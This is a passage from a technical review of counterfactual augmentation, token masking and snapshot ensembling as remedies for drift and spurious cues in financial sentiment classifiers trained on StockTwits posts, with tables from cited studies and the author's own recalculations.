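| Original reviews | 85.4 | – | 90.3 | – |
| With human edits | 88.4 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| With Wang and Culotta's edits | 86.8 | 87.8 | 83.8 | 88.8 |

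The penalties helped in every case. But RoBERTa with automatic edits and penalties still scored 1.5 points below RoBERTa trained on the original reviews alone, so the penalties did not fully make up for poor edits. Guo and colleagues' StockTwits experiment used automatic edits without these penalties, the worst combination for RoBERTa in this table.

Fan and colleagues also report that human edits generally work better than an equal amount of original data, for both sentiment and inference. Huang and colleagues' result on inference conflicts with this, and neither paper resolves the difference. The evidence for human edits is fairly good for sentiment, the task that matters here. But all of it concerns changes of source, and a month of drift is usually a smaller change than a move from film reviews to restaurant reviews.

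The penalties also reduced errors on sentences whose sentiment depends on their structure, such as a review that calls a film predictable but then praises its style and depth. The classifier trained on human edits tended to misread these sentences because editors had mostly changed words, so it had learned to rely on words rather than structure. Posts such as "Bad quarter, but I'm holding" pose the same difficulty.

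### Counterfactuals written by language models

A language model can edit whole phrases, instead of only swapping single words as dictionary-based methods do. A model prompted to reverse "Tesla will beat its delivery targets" can write "Tesla will miss its delivery targets", although "miss" is not the usual antonym of "beat".

Early results varied with the model that generated the counterfactuals. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) tested sentiment classifiers trained on a handful of labelled examples. Adding counterfactual edits from the largest Llama 2 chat model raised their average accuracy from 60.2% to 72.0%, while adding edits from two smaller models without chat training lowered it.

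More recent methods check each edit and try again if it fails. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model writes an edit and a classifier labels it. If the label has not changed, the language model gets feedback, such as which words influenced the classifier most, and revises the edit up to five times. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on IMDB reviews with different sets of added examples.

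| Examples added to training | Original reviews | Reviews edited by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 50.1 |
| Single attempt, guided by important words | 61.4 | 70.8 |
| Repeated attempts, with feedback from gradients | 93.1 | 90.1 |
| Written by people | 92.7 | 91.3 |

All the generated edits came from the same model, OLMo2-7B, so most of the difference in their results comes from the procedure used to generate them. When the model was allowed repeated attempts, its edits were about as useful as human ones. However, the starting accuracy of 77.9% is low compared with the 85.2% that BERT reached on original reviews in Fan and colleagues' experiment with a small subset of IMDB, so part of the gain may come from simply having more training data. On natural language inference, the generated edits brought little or no improvement, while human edits of the second sentence raised accuracy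 from 40.9% to 58.4%.

Using a classifier to check counterfactual edits is risky when the classifier relies on spurious cues. A StockTwits model that associates "Tesla" with bullish posts might change its prediction if an edit only removed the name. The edit would pass the check, and training on it with a reversed label would strengthen the cue that the augmentation was meant to weaken. An edit used for training has to change how a human reader would label the post, and a changed prediction doesn't establish that.

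People often disagree with the automatic check. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, asked 90 native English speakers to label edits made by five language models, each prompted in two ways. This gave ten sets of film-review edits, and by the speakers' labels only 42% to 73% of the edits in each set reversed the sentiment. In nine of the ten sets, every automatic judge counted more reversals than people did. Each set had only 45 edits, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gaps were often above 20 points. If 60% of edits succeed and the firm adds one edit per original post, about 20% of its training labels will be wrong.

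Stricter checks can reduce these errors. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, study reviews that express separate opinions about different aspects of a product, such as a laptop's battery and its screen. Their system finds the phrase that expresses a chosen opinion, rewrites only that phrase to reverse the opinion, and repairs the grammar. It then rejects any edit that fails to reverse the chosen opinion, changes another one, strays too far from the original, reads badly, or contradicts itself. About 69% of the edits pass these checks.

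Replacing words using a sentiment dictionary produced phrases such as a trackpad that is "poor and smooth". Even after filtering, 46.7% of these edits contained such contradictions, compared with 4.6% of the full system's checked edits. Adding the dictionary edits to the training data lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 86.8%, while adding the checked edits raised it to 88.4%. On counterfactual test pairs, accuracy was 62.8% with no added examples, 64.1% with dictionary edits and 74.6% with checked edits. If the same system generated the test pairs, as it did in the paper's other robustness test, the 74.6% overstates the benefit of the checked edits.

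*Macro* (2026) also found that results depend on the quality of the examples, in this case for multilingual topic classification. Generated examples from one source lowered accuracy on the paper's two datasets by 0.8% and 2.2%, while the paper's own, better examples improved accuracy on both.

It is still unknown whether well-checked edits would have helped on StockTwits, because none of these studies trained a classifier on one month and tested it on the next. A firm can find out at modest cost. It can first have someone label 100 generated posts without seeing the intended labels, to estimate how many of those labels are wrong. If few are, it can rerun past months with three training sets: the original posts, the original posts plus edits, and the original posts plus as many extra real posts as there were edits.

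## The three methods compared on StockTwits posts

Guo and colleagues tested combining models, masking tokens and augmenting data on the same posts. They used data from January 2014 to June 2015 to fit the error detector and the regression, and to choose the 250 tokens to mask and the 434 words to replace. They scored the methods on posts from July 2015 to December 2016. They trained all the classifiers by sequential fine-tuning, the method that had given the highest scores in the rolling test.

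The table gives average F1. The "change" columns compare each method with the same classifier left alone.

| Classifier | Method | In-sample F1 | Change | Out-of-sample F1 | Change | F1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 80.13 | – | 78.07 | – | 2.05 |
| | Combining versions | 80.13 | 0 | 78.70 | +0.63 | 1.42 |
| | Masking | 78.04 | −2.09 | 75.87 | −2.20 | 2.18 |
| | Augmentation | 76.91 | −3.22 | 74.88 | −3.19 | 2.02 |
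| RoBERTa | None | 81.87 | – | 80.25 | – | 1.62 |
| | Combining versions | 81.87 | 0 | 80.61 | +0.36 | 1.26 |
| | Masking | 81.12 | −0.75 | 79.14 | −1.11 | 1.98 |
| | Augmentation | 79.68 | −2.19 | 77.59 | −2.66 | 2.09 |
| FinBERT | None | 77.46 | – | 75.44 | – | 2.01 |
| | Combining versions | 77.46 | 0 | 76.09 | +0.65 | 1.36 |
| | Masking | 76.57 | −0.89 | 74.49 | −0.95 | 2.08 |
| | Augmentation | 73.92 | −3.54 | 72.02 | −3.42 | 1.91 |

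(Some drops differ by 0.01 from the gap between the two scores because of rounding.)

Combining earlier model versions was the only method that raised out-of-sample F1, and it did so for all three classifiers. Masking and augmentation lowered F1 in both periods, even on posts from the month the classifiers had just trained on.

The gains from combining are small. Based on BERT's class scores in the rolling test, raising F1 by 0.63 points takes about three more correct labels per 1,000 posts if all the newly correct posts are bearish, or five if all are bullish. In a monthly test set of about 1,750 posts, that is five to nine posts. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa alone raises out-of-sample F1 by 2.18 points, more than three times the gain from combining. A firm that still runs BERT should try a better classifier before it builds an error detector.

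### Why the F1 drop is a poor way to rank the methods

Guo and colleagues apply combining only to the following month's posts, so in-sample F1 cannot change. This is reasonable for a deployed system, which only classifies new posts, but it means that any out-of-sample gain reduces the F1 drop, whatever caused the gain. Averaging several models often improves predictions a little even without drift. If combining had also raised BERT's in-sample F1 by 0.63 points, the F1 drop would have stayed at 2.05, and the method would have looked like a general improvement instead of a remedy for drift. Running the combined models on in-sample posts too would show which it is.

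Augmentation lowers the F1 of both BERT and FinBERT by more than three points in-sample and out-of-sample. The drop between the two periods shrinks slightly, from 2.05 to 2.02 for BERT and from 2.01 to 1.91 for FinBERT, but this isn't a gain in robustness, because it happens only because the classifiers lose slightly more in-sample than out-of-sample.

Guo and colleagues report that combining earlier model versions reduces the F1 drop by 31% for BERT, 26% for RoBERTa and 32% for FinBERT. Their table supports the figures for BERT and FinBERT but gives 22% for RoBERTa, since (1.62 − 1.26)/1.62 = 0.22. A 26% reduction would need a drop of 1.20 instead of 1.26, a small difference that may be a typing error. The gains in F1 are also smaller than the percentages may suggest, because each percentage is a share of a loss of about two points.

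That loss was unusually small during the test period. Over all 35 pairs of months, BERT's accuracy dropped by an average of 3.31 points. If the two experiments used the same classifiers, the drop must have averaged about 4.5 points in the first half of the data, more than twice as much as in the second. The early classifiers had had fewer updates, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison covers the months when there was less accuracy to recover, so it gives little idea of how well combining model versions would work in a worse period.

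### Whether the methods competed on equal terms

The masked and augmented classifiers may have started at a disadvantage. Guo and colleagues altered only the posts from July 2015 onward and trained "a new NDOM model" on the masked ones (NDOM is their term for sequential fine-tuning). They do not say whether the new series began from the June 2015 snapshot or from the original pretrained model, which had not been trained on any StockTwits posts.

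The series of unaltered classifiers almost certainly did not restart in July. Even in the first test month, combining needs the two previous snapshots, and the error detector had learned from earlier snapshots. BERT's scores also support this. Its out-of-sample F1 averaged 78.07 in the test period and 75.8 over all 35 pairs, so it must have averaged about 73.7 in the first half. A series that restarted in July would probably have repeated some of those low early scores.

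Much of the loss from masking could come from starting a new series of models. In the rolling test, BERT trained from scratch on a single month scored 67.8 on the next one, about ten points below the unaltered series here. If a new series started ten points behind and halved the gap with every monthly update, it would average 1.2 points below the continuous series over 17 pairs of months, even on identical posts. RoBERTa lost 1.11 points with masking and FinBERT lost 0.95, so under this assumption masking itself might have done no harm. Augmentation's losses of 2.66 to 3.42 points are harder to explain this way, unless the new series caught up much more slowly.

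The amount of tuning also differed. For the error detector, Guo and colleagues tried three learning rates and two batch sizes, and they settled on three snapshots by experiment. They report only one setting for each rival method. Token masking might have done less damage with a shorter list of tokens. They also don't say which months they used to choose the number of snapshots. If they used the test months, the reported gains are slightly too high. Madaan and colleagues criticize earlier work on reusing snapshots for this practice.

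### What the results cannot show

The paper reports no error bars or monthly results, so readers cannot tell whether combining helped in most months or only in a few. For BERT, the gain is roughly 80 to 150 more correct labels over the whole test period. Whether chance could produce that gain depends on how many labels the regression changed. If it changed 1,000, and each change was as likely to be wrong as right, the net number of correct labels would typically shift by about 32, so a gain of 80 would be unlikely. With 5,000 changes, the typical shift would be about 71, and a gain of 80 would be weak evidence that combining helped. The detector probably flagged around 7,000 posts, so either number of changes is possible.

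All three classifiers improved, which makes luck less likely, but the three results are not independent because the classifiers are similar networks that classified the same posts in the same months. Random variation between training runs also affects the results for masking and augmentation, because those methods train new classifiers. Combining uses existing classifiers, so its comparison with the current model is more reliable.

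**The results don't show which part of the combining method produces the gain.** Guo and colleagues don't test the method without the detector, or a plain average of the three snapshots, which would need neither add-on model. The improvement could come entirely from averaging, and the detector could add nothing or even prevent some corrections.

The comparison also leaves out masking only at inference, which would not have required training a new model. The biography tests by Matton and colleagues give some idea of what to expect. Removing signs of gender helped greatly when 95% of the training examples fitted the link between gender and occupation. When 75% did, it raised AUC only from 0.878 to 0.946 on test data where the link was reversed. With no link in training, AUC fell slightly, from 0.949 to 0.946. Most single words in StockTwits posts are probably weak cues, so masking even a perfect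 list of tokens might bring only a small gain.

The one-month horizon is another limit, because the three snapshots are never more than one, two and three months old. If the firm went five more months without updating its classifier, the snapshots would be six, seven and eight months old. The newest would then have less of an advantage over the others, so combining them might introduce fewer errors, but all three might also share more outdated associations. The second possibility is a real concern because Madaan and colleagues found that the benefit of averaging past snapshots' parameters often shrank as they tested further into the future.

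The posts also come from a single social network, and Guo and colleagues warn that news articles and analysts' reports may behave differently. They leave open how classification errors translate into trading losses.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

The missing comparisons need only a few additional versions of the same test. Each row of the table changes one thing.

| Version to test | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
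|---|---|---|
| Equal average of three snapshots, on every post | Current model | Averaging, without add-on models |
| Fitted weights, on every post | Equal average, on every post | The regression |
| Fitted weights, on flagged posts | Fitted weights, on every post | The detector |
| Fitted weights, on the least confident posts | Fitted weights, on flagged posts | The detector's advantage over a simple confidence rule |
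| Unaltered posts, new series from July 2015 | Unaltered posts, continuous series | The cost of starting again |
| Masked or augmented posts, new series from July 2015 | Unaltered posts, new series from July 2015 | Altering the training posts |
| Masking at inference only | Current model | Masking without retraining |

The first four versions need only the stored snapshots and their predictions, so a firm with an archive could test them quickly. The confidence rule should select the same share of posts as the detector, about a quarter for BERT. Random selection doesn't need testing, because combining on a random quarter of the posts would give, on average, a quarter of the net corrections from combining on every post. The detector is useful only if it does better than both random selection and combining on every post.

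The comparison is cleaner if both the altered and unaltered series start afresh. Starting the masked and augmented series from the June 2015 snapshot would take less training, but that snapshot has already learned the spurious cues, and masking them in later months would not necessarily remove their influence on its parameters.

The researchers should train each series several times with different random seeds and report the difference from the current model for every month. They should also move the date that separates the fitting period from the test period. *ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) points out that a single fixed split can mislead if it coincides with an unusual event, such as Brexit or the COVID-19 lockdowns. A market turn just after June 2015 could likewise make the fitted weights look worse than they usually are.

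The researchers could extend the horizon by testing every model on all the later months. They would fill in the future cells of Holzinger and Colletti's drift matrix twice, once for the current model and once for the combined system. Training cutoffs from July 2015 to November 2016 give 153 pairs of a cutoff and a later test month. Subtracting one matrix from the other would show how the gain from combining models changes as the current model ages. The regression would need separate weights for each gap between cutoff and test month, because the original weights are for snapshots one to three months old.

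In *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, Liu, Han and Huang (2026) describe a system that uses a detector to flag texts affected by drift, finds similar labelled texts from the past, and updates the classifier on altered copies of those past texts. They tested the system by removing or replacing one component at a time, and averaged every score over three random seeds. When they replaced the detector with random selection, average F1 fell by 2.8 points on clinical notes, 7.4 on European laws and 18.8 on computer science abstracts. Flagging texts only by their distance from the training data was nearly as good as the full detector on the clinical notes (51.6 against 52.1) but far worse on the abstracts (23.0 against 49.8). A detector's value can therefore vary greatly between datasets, so a test on StockTwits alone would not settle how useful a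 detector is.

### Replications and later work

No published study appears to have repeated the StockTwits comparison or tested its method of combining model versions on other data. Access to the posts may be one obstacle. Guo and colleagues collected posts only up to 2016 because StockTwits had restricted its API.

Several later papers cite the study without testing its method, including the survey *Language Modeling for the Future of Finance* (2025) and *Beyond Surface Similarity* (2024), which looks for changes of meaning in companies' annual reports. Two others, mentioned earlier for their test designs, are relevant to parts of the comparison.

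Santosh and colleagues tested sequential fine-tuning on six legal classification datasets, scoring each model on the period after its training data, as in the rolling test, but with periods of one or two years instead of a month. Sequential fine-tuning did better than training on all the data in mixed order on three of the datasets, but it relied too heavily on recent data in the other three. Methods that preserve earlier learning, such as replaying old examples, reduced this problem. The StockTwits comparison doesn't include such methods, and a firm whose classifier forgets too much might gain more from replaying old posts than from using old snapshots. Replay changes how a model is trained, so it would help the firm's next model but not its current one.

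Liu and colleagues' result is more encouraging for augmentation than the StockTwits result. Their altered copies replace technical terms with synonyms and, unlike counterfactual examples, keep the original label. Without the synonyms, their system's average F1 was 4.0 points lower on clinical notes, 1.6 lower on European laws and 6.1 lower on computer science abstracts. Their data span years, and new terminology is a large part of the drift, which synonyms address directly. By contrast, a bullish StockTwits post about Tesla that turns out to be misleading a month later has no outdated term to replace.

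Madaan and colleagues ran the closest later test of reusing old snapshots, and their averages of past parameters did worse than the latest model. This makes a plain average of the snapshots' predictions the most important baseline missing from the StockTwits comparison. If that average also did worse than the current model, the gain would have to come from choosing which posts to combine predictions for or from the fitted weights.

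## Why removing spurious cues can lower accuracy

A spurious cue is useful for as long as it stays associated with the label. Suppose a genuine cue points to the right label for 70% of posts every month, a spurious cue does so for 80% of posts this month, and, for any given label, the two cues are right or wrong independently. The spurious cue is right and the genuine cue wrong on 24% of posts (0.8 × 0.3), while the reverse is true on 14% (0.7 × 0.2). The best rule is therefore to always follow the spurious cue, which gives 80% accuracy.

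Next month, the accuracy of a model that follows this rule will equal the spurious cue's rate of agreement with the label. If that rate falls to 75%, the model loses five points to drift but still beats a model without the cue, which would score 70%. Removing the cue improves accuracy only if the rate falls below 70%.

Following the cue can be more accurate on average even if the cue occasionally reverses. If it agrees with the label 80% of the time in nine months out of ten and 40% in the tenth, following it gives an average accuracy of 76%, compared with a steady 70% without it. A firm that cannot tolerate a month at 40% might still prefer the steady 70%.

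Two earlier results fit this pattern. Removing signs of gender from biographies lowered AUC when gender still predicted occupation but raised it when that link reversed. Counterfactual augmentation lowered accuracy on original IMDB reviews but raised it on edited ones.

On StockTwits, BERT's F1 fell by only about two points after a month. In the example, a two-point fall would leave the spurious cue's agreement at 78%, and removing the cue would lower accuracy by eight points. The small drop suggests that most of the cues BERT relied on still held a month later, which would help explain why masking and augmentation lowered F1. This is an inference, because Guo and colleagues do not report how many of BERT's cues still held. They measured how far each token's link to the labels moved between months, but combined the changes into one total per pair of months. The inference is weaker if BERT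 classifies most posts by genuine cues. If only a fifth of posts depended on spurious cues, a two-point loss overall would be a ten-point loss on those posts. Agreement would then fall from 80% to 70%, and removing the cue would not change accuracy.

In the example, the spurious cue has influence because the genuine cue is unreliable. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) similarly argues that, in linear models, non-causal features get no weight on average if the causal features are recorded exactly, but get some if those records are noisy. Sarcasm is one source of such noise in investors' posts.

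Real networks do not always rely on the more predictive cue, though. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes networks that rely on a less predictive cue because it is easier to extract. If a network relied on a company name that was right 65% of the time instead of a genuine cue that was right 70% of the time, removing the name would improve accuracy immediately.

### When the genuine features are enough

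Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the genuine features determine the answer exactly. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves this for overparameterized linear regression, which has more features than training examples. The correct answer is y = θ·z, where z is a list of genuine features and θ their true weights. The spurious feature is s = β·z, so it adds no information to z.

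Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly in this setting. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent often does. They compare a full model, which uses z and s, with a core model, which uses only z.

In the simplest case, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z = (1, 0), s = 1 and y = 2, so it gives no information about z₂.

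- The core model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, for a sum of squares of 4.
- The full model puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a sum of squares of 2. It predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

The full model effectively gives z₂ a weight of α, even though z₂ never varied in the training data. The true weight is 2 and the core model's is 0, so the full model's weight is closer to the true one whenever α is between 0 and 4. The table shows the predictions for a new input of (1, 1), for which the correct answer is 4.

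| α | Value of s | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In general, the full model gives the spurious feature this weight:

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

Π keeps only the directions that the training data cover. Here it keeps the first feature, so w = (2 × 1)/(1 + 1 × 1) = 1. The full model has the lower error if w is between zero and twice the weight that would best fit the unseen directions in the test data. Removing the spurious cue may therefore help one group of test examples and hurt another if the groups vary in different unseen features.

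In text, an unseen direction might be a phrase that appeared in none of the month's training posts. A company name that tends to appear with such phrases could help the classifier predict the right label without having learned anything about the phrases.

Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can raise or lower the error even when the dataset is balanced, meaning that the feature is unrelated to the label. The effect depends on the genuine features. Counterfactual augmentation aims for roughly this balance when it puts "free" under both labels. The weight w depends on how the training examples resemble one another in the genuine features as well as on how often s and y occur together.

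#### Tests on images and comments

Khani and Liang ran three experiments with 500 to 1,000 labelled examples each. In the first, a network classifies the left digit in a pair of handwritten digits, and the right digit matches it 90% of the time. In the second, a network predicts whether a celebrity in a photo is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The third uses logistic regression to detect toxic comments. Its spurious features are 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", which are replaced with a generic token in the core model's input.

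The test data have the same associations as the training data, so there is no drift. The last column is for the self-training remedy described below.

| Test and group | Share of test data | Full model | Core model | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all | 100% | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Digits, both the same | 90% | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Digits, different | 10% | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
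| Photos, all | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Photos, lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Photos, earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Comments, all | 100% | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

Removing spurious cues lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, but it raised accuracy by 25.8 points for people wearing only earrings. In toxicity detection, it narrowed the largest gap between identity terms in accuracy on toxic comments from 70.1 to 28.4 points.

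A fairly small shift would make removing the cue worthwhile in the digit test. Based on the two group scores, the core model would become more accurate than the full model if the share of mismatched pairs rose from 10% to about 14%. This is a change of about four points in the cue's agreement, compared with ten in the two-cue example.

The gap between the two models narrowed as Khani and Liang added training data. A firm with about 8,000 labelled posts a month may therefore lose less accuracy from removing spurious cues, although BERT has far more parameters than the firm has labelled posts.

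#### Self-training

Their remedy, robust self-training, keeps most of the full model's accuracy without using the spurious feature at inference:

1. Train the full model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with the spurious feature removed.

The new model learns to reproduce the full model's predictions from the genuine features. In the linear setting, it matches them exactly if there are more unlabelled examples than features. In the experiments, self-training recovered all of the lost accuracy on digits, 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost on photos and 0.6 of the 1.1 lost on comments. Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining loss on comments to annotators who labelled some harmless mentions of an identity as toxic.

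A firm using StockTwits data would have unlabelled posts for self-training, since Guo and colleagues kept only posts that users had tagged. But the new model can learn the full model's mistakes. On mismatched digits, it scored 56.7%, closer to the full model's 53.4% than to the core model's 64.1%. If the May classifier associates "Tesla" with bullish posts, it will mark many unlabelled posts about the company as bullish. A new model trained on those posts with the name removed could learn the same association from related words. Self-training also requires retraining, so a firm could use it only at the next update.

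### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Khani and Liang also show why masking a company's name might make a classifier rely more on mentions of its products. In their example, the true weights are (2, 2, 2), and the two spurious features are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The one training example is again informative only about z₁. A model that uses both spurious features gives each a weight of 2/3, but removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1.

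Removing a spurious feature helps some inputs and hurts others. The model's effective weight on z₃ moves from −2 to 0, closer to the true value of 2, while its weight on z₂ moves from −2 to −3. A small effect of this kind appeared in the lipstick test, where removing hair colour as a second spurious feature lowered worst-case accuracy from 68.5% to 66.7%. This measure counts a photo as correct only if changing the earrings feature cannot make the prediction wrong.

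Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found much larger effects in image classifiers. They pasted each car onto an urban or rural background, beside a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task was to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

The table shows results for a method that gives more weight to the groups of training images on which the model does worst. The method needs labels for the spurious cues, and the table includes runs with labels for one cue and runs with labels for both. The last two columns give the loss of accuracy, in points, when only one cue is mismatched.

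| Cue labels used | Accuracy with usual cues | Loss, mismatched background | Loss, mismatched object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Correcting for one cue more than doubled the loss from the other. Correcting for both reduced both losses but lowered ordinary accuracy by six points.

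The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. In ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 classes, many training images of cartons carry a watermark, which classifiers use as a cue. Training on images with altered textures made classifiers rely less on texture, but adding a watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the 6-point difference is three images.

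A masking list for StockTwits would have to cover a company's name, stock symbol, products and executives to keep the classifier from switching to a related word. Guo and colleagues chose their 250 tokens one by one, so related words may not all be on the list. If "Tesla" is masked and "Musk" is not, the classifier may rely more on "Musk", whose association with the label could reverse in the same month as that of "Tesla".

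### Averaging models that use different cues

Averaging models' predictions reduces the damage any one spurious cue can do, without removing the cues. Suppose a genuine cue is right 70% of the time, two spurious cues are each right 75% of the time, and the three are independent given the label. One model uses the genuine cue and the first spurious cue, and another uses the genuine cue and the second. Each model is 75% accurate. If both give accurate probabilities, averaging them produces the same labels as a majority vote of the three cues, which is right 82.5% of the time.

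If the second spurious cue then falls to 50%, the model that relies on it also falls to 50%, while the average falls only to 72.5%. The other model, at 75%, would be slightly better than the average, but the firm could not have known in advance which cue would fail.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, develop this argument for tasks with three or more classes, where averaging can do something more surprising. Suppose two models classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. Given a dog with camel-like brown fur standing on grass, they produce these scores:

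| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When there are more than two labels, averaging two models' scores can give the right label even if both models are wrong. This cannot happen with two labels, as on StockTwits, because if both models give a bullish post a score below 0.5, the average is also below 0.5.

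The benefit also shrinks as the models share more spurious cues. In the theory of Lin and colleagues, a model's accuracy under shift rises with this quantity:

t = ((1 − p)n_s + n_v) / √n_s

Here n_v is the number of genuine cues the model uses, n_s the number of spurious ones, and p the probability that a spurious cue has lost its link to the label. For two models with the same numbers of cues, averaging their outputs multiplies t by √(2/(1 + o)), where o is the share of spurious cues they have in common. The factor is 1.41 with no overlap, 1.15 when half are shared, and 1 (no gain) when all are.

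In a simulation with p = 0.9, two models that each used two genuine and three spurious cues scored about 86.6% separately. Their average scored 97.4% when they had no cues in common, and 94.0% when they shared one cue of each type.

The researchers then trained networks on handwritten digits with coloured patches. In one dataset, each image had 32 patches, each a separate spurious cue. In the other, the patches together formed a single cue. The table gives accuracy when each cue had an 80% chance of taking a random colour instead of the usual one.

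| Networks averaged | 32 spurious cues | One spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

With only one spurious cue to learn, even 16 networks did no better than one.

### Why monthly snapshots may be too alike

The networks in that test started from different random parameters, which helped them learn different cues, but sequentially fine-tuned snapshots all descend from one pretrained model. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) reports that models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint end up in the same low-error region of parameter space and have limited diversity. Ensembles improved when training explored more of that region, but got worse when it left the region, because the models lost the benefits of pretraining.

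*Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) points out that this is hard to avoid because developers rarely publish more than one copy of an expensive pretrained model. A firm with snapshots also faces a tradeoff, since models whose parameters are close together are safer to merge but have less to gain from averaging.

Saving versions more often may not help. *Snapshot Ensembles* (2017) compared versions saved during a single training run. With an ordinary learning-rate schedule, the late versions appeared to lie in the same minimum and probably added little diversity. Earlier versions differed more but made many more errors. The paper's method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate to push the model into different minima. Its ensembles did about as well as two independently trained models, using the compute needed to train one.

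Unlike those versions, monthly snapshots gain some diversity from training on different posts. If "Tesla" was a bullish cue in April and a bearish one in May, the two snapshots may well disagree about it. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the snapshots' predictions differ, so it is unknown how far this diversity offsets the snapshots' common origin for StockTwits.

### When ensembles keep the shortcut

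Even independently trained models tend to rely on the same shortcut if it is easy enough. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) trained ensembles on images in which several cues always appeared together. Without an explicit incentive to differ, the models relied only on the easiest cues, such as colour. With that incentive and generated images that broke up the usual combinations, at most 11% of the models shifted away from colour in one dataset, and at most 23% shifted away from ethnicity in another.

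In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) varied how hard the shortcut was to learn. Each handwritten digit was placed on photographs from its own set of backgrounds. Memorizing the backgrounds is easy with one per digit and much harder with 64. The test images paired the same backgrounds with the wrong digits.

Averaging eight networks helped most in the middle of this range. With eight backgrounds per digit, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 88.4%, and the share of predictions that matched the background's usual digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. With four backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more, single networks already scored above 91% and had little room to improve.

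Those results came from training with squared error loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for text classifiers, the largest gain was 5.3 points. One larger network can also outperform a pair of smaller ones with the same total number of parameters, and did so by 25.4 points with 16 backgrounds per digit. Hidayat did not test snapshots.

Accuracy also depends on how the predictions are combined. Li and colleagues trained four output layers on a shared network, one using ordinary images and three using images altered to counter the watermark, texture or background shortcut. A small classifier estimated which kind of shift each test image showed and weighted the four layers accordingly. With this weighting, adding a watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 17.8 points for a plain average of the four layers. The StockTwits regression gives each snapshot the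 same weight on every flagged post, so it cannot give a snapshot more weight on the posts that snapshot classifies best.

### Pairing a standard model with a robust one

Instead of choosing between a model that uses spurious cues and one that avoids them, an operator can average the two. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, do this in three steps:

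1. Train a standard model and a robust one, for example by removing spurious features from the second model's inputs.
2. Adjust each model's temperature until its average confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.
3. Average the two models' probabilities.

The second step keeps an overconfident model from dominating the average. The operator needs no data from the new conditions. The table shows average accuracy over eleven natural shifts, such as new locations, new animal species and photographs in place of sketches.

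| Model | Original conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

The ensemble beat both of its members in both settings. Kumar and colleagues also tried pairing two standard models and pairing two robust ones. Neither did as well, so the gain did not come merely from running two models.

In the paper's simplified theory, the ensemble is at least as accurate as both the standard and the robust model if the spurious cue disappears or becomes less informative. If the cue reverses, the ensemble's accuracy falls between theirs. Three further datasets had reversed cues, including one in which mentions of a Christian identity went from indicating harmless comments to indicating toxic ones. On the worst-performing group in each dataset, accuracy averaged 61% for the standard model and 83% for the robust model.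 The paper's overall averages imply about 75% for the ensemble.

This method would therefore work well in a month when fewer investors mention Tesla, or when the name predicts the label less well. If most posts naming Tesla turn bearish, the robust model alone should do better.

Averaging the calibrated models equally gave 74.7% accuracy under shift across all 14 datasets. Fitting the weights to the original data instead lowered accuracy to 72.1%, below the robust model's 74.6% on its own. The StockTwits regression avoids part of this problem because it fits its weights to predictions on later posts.

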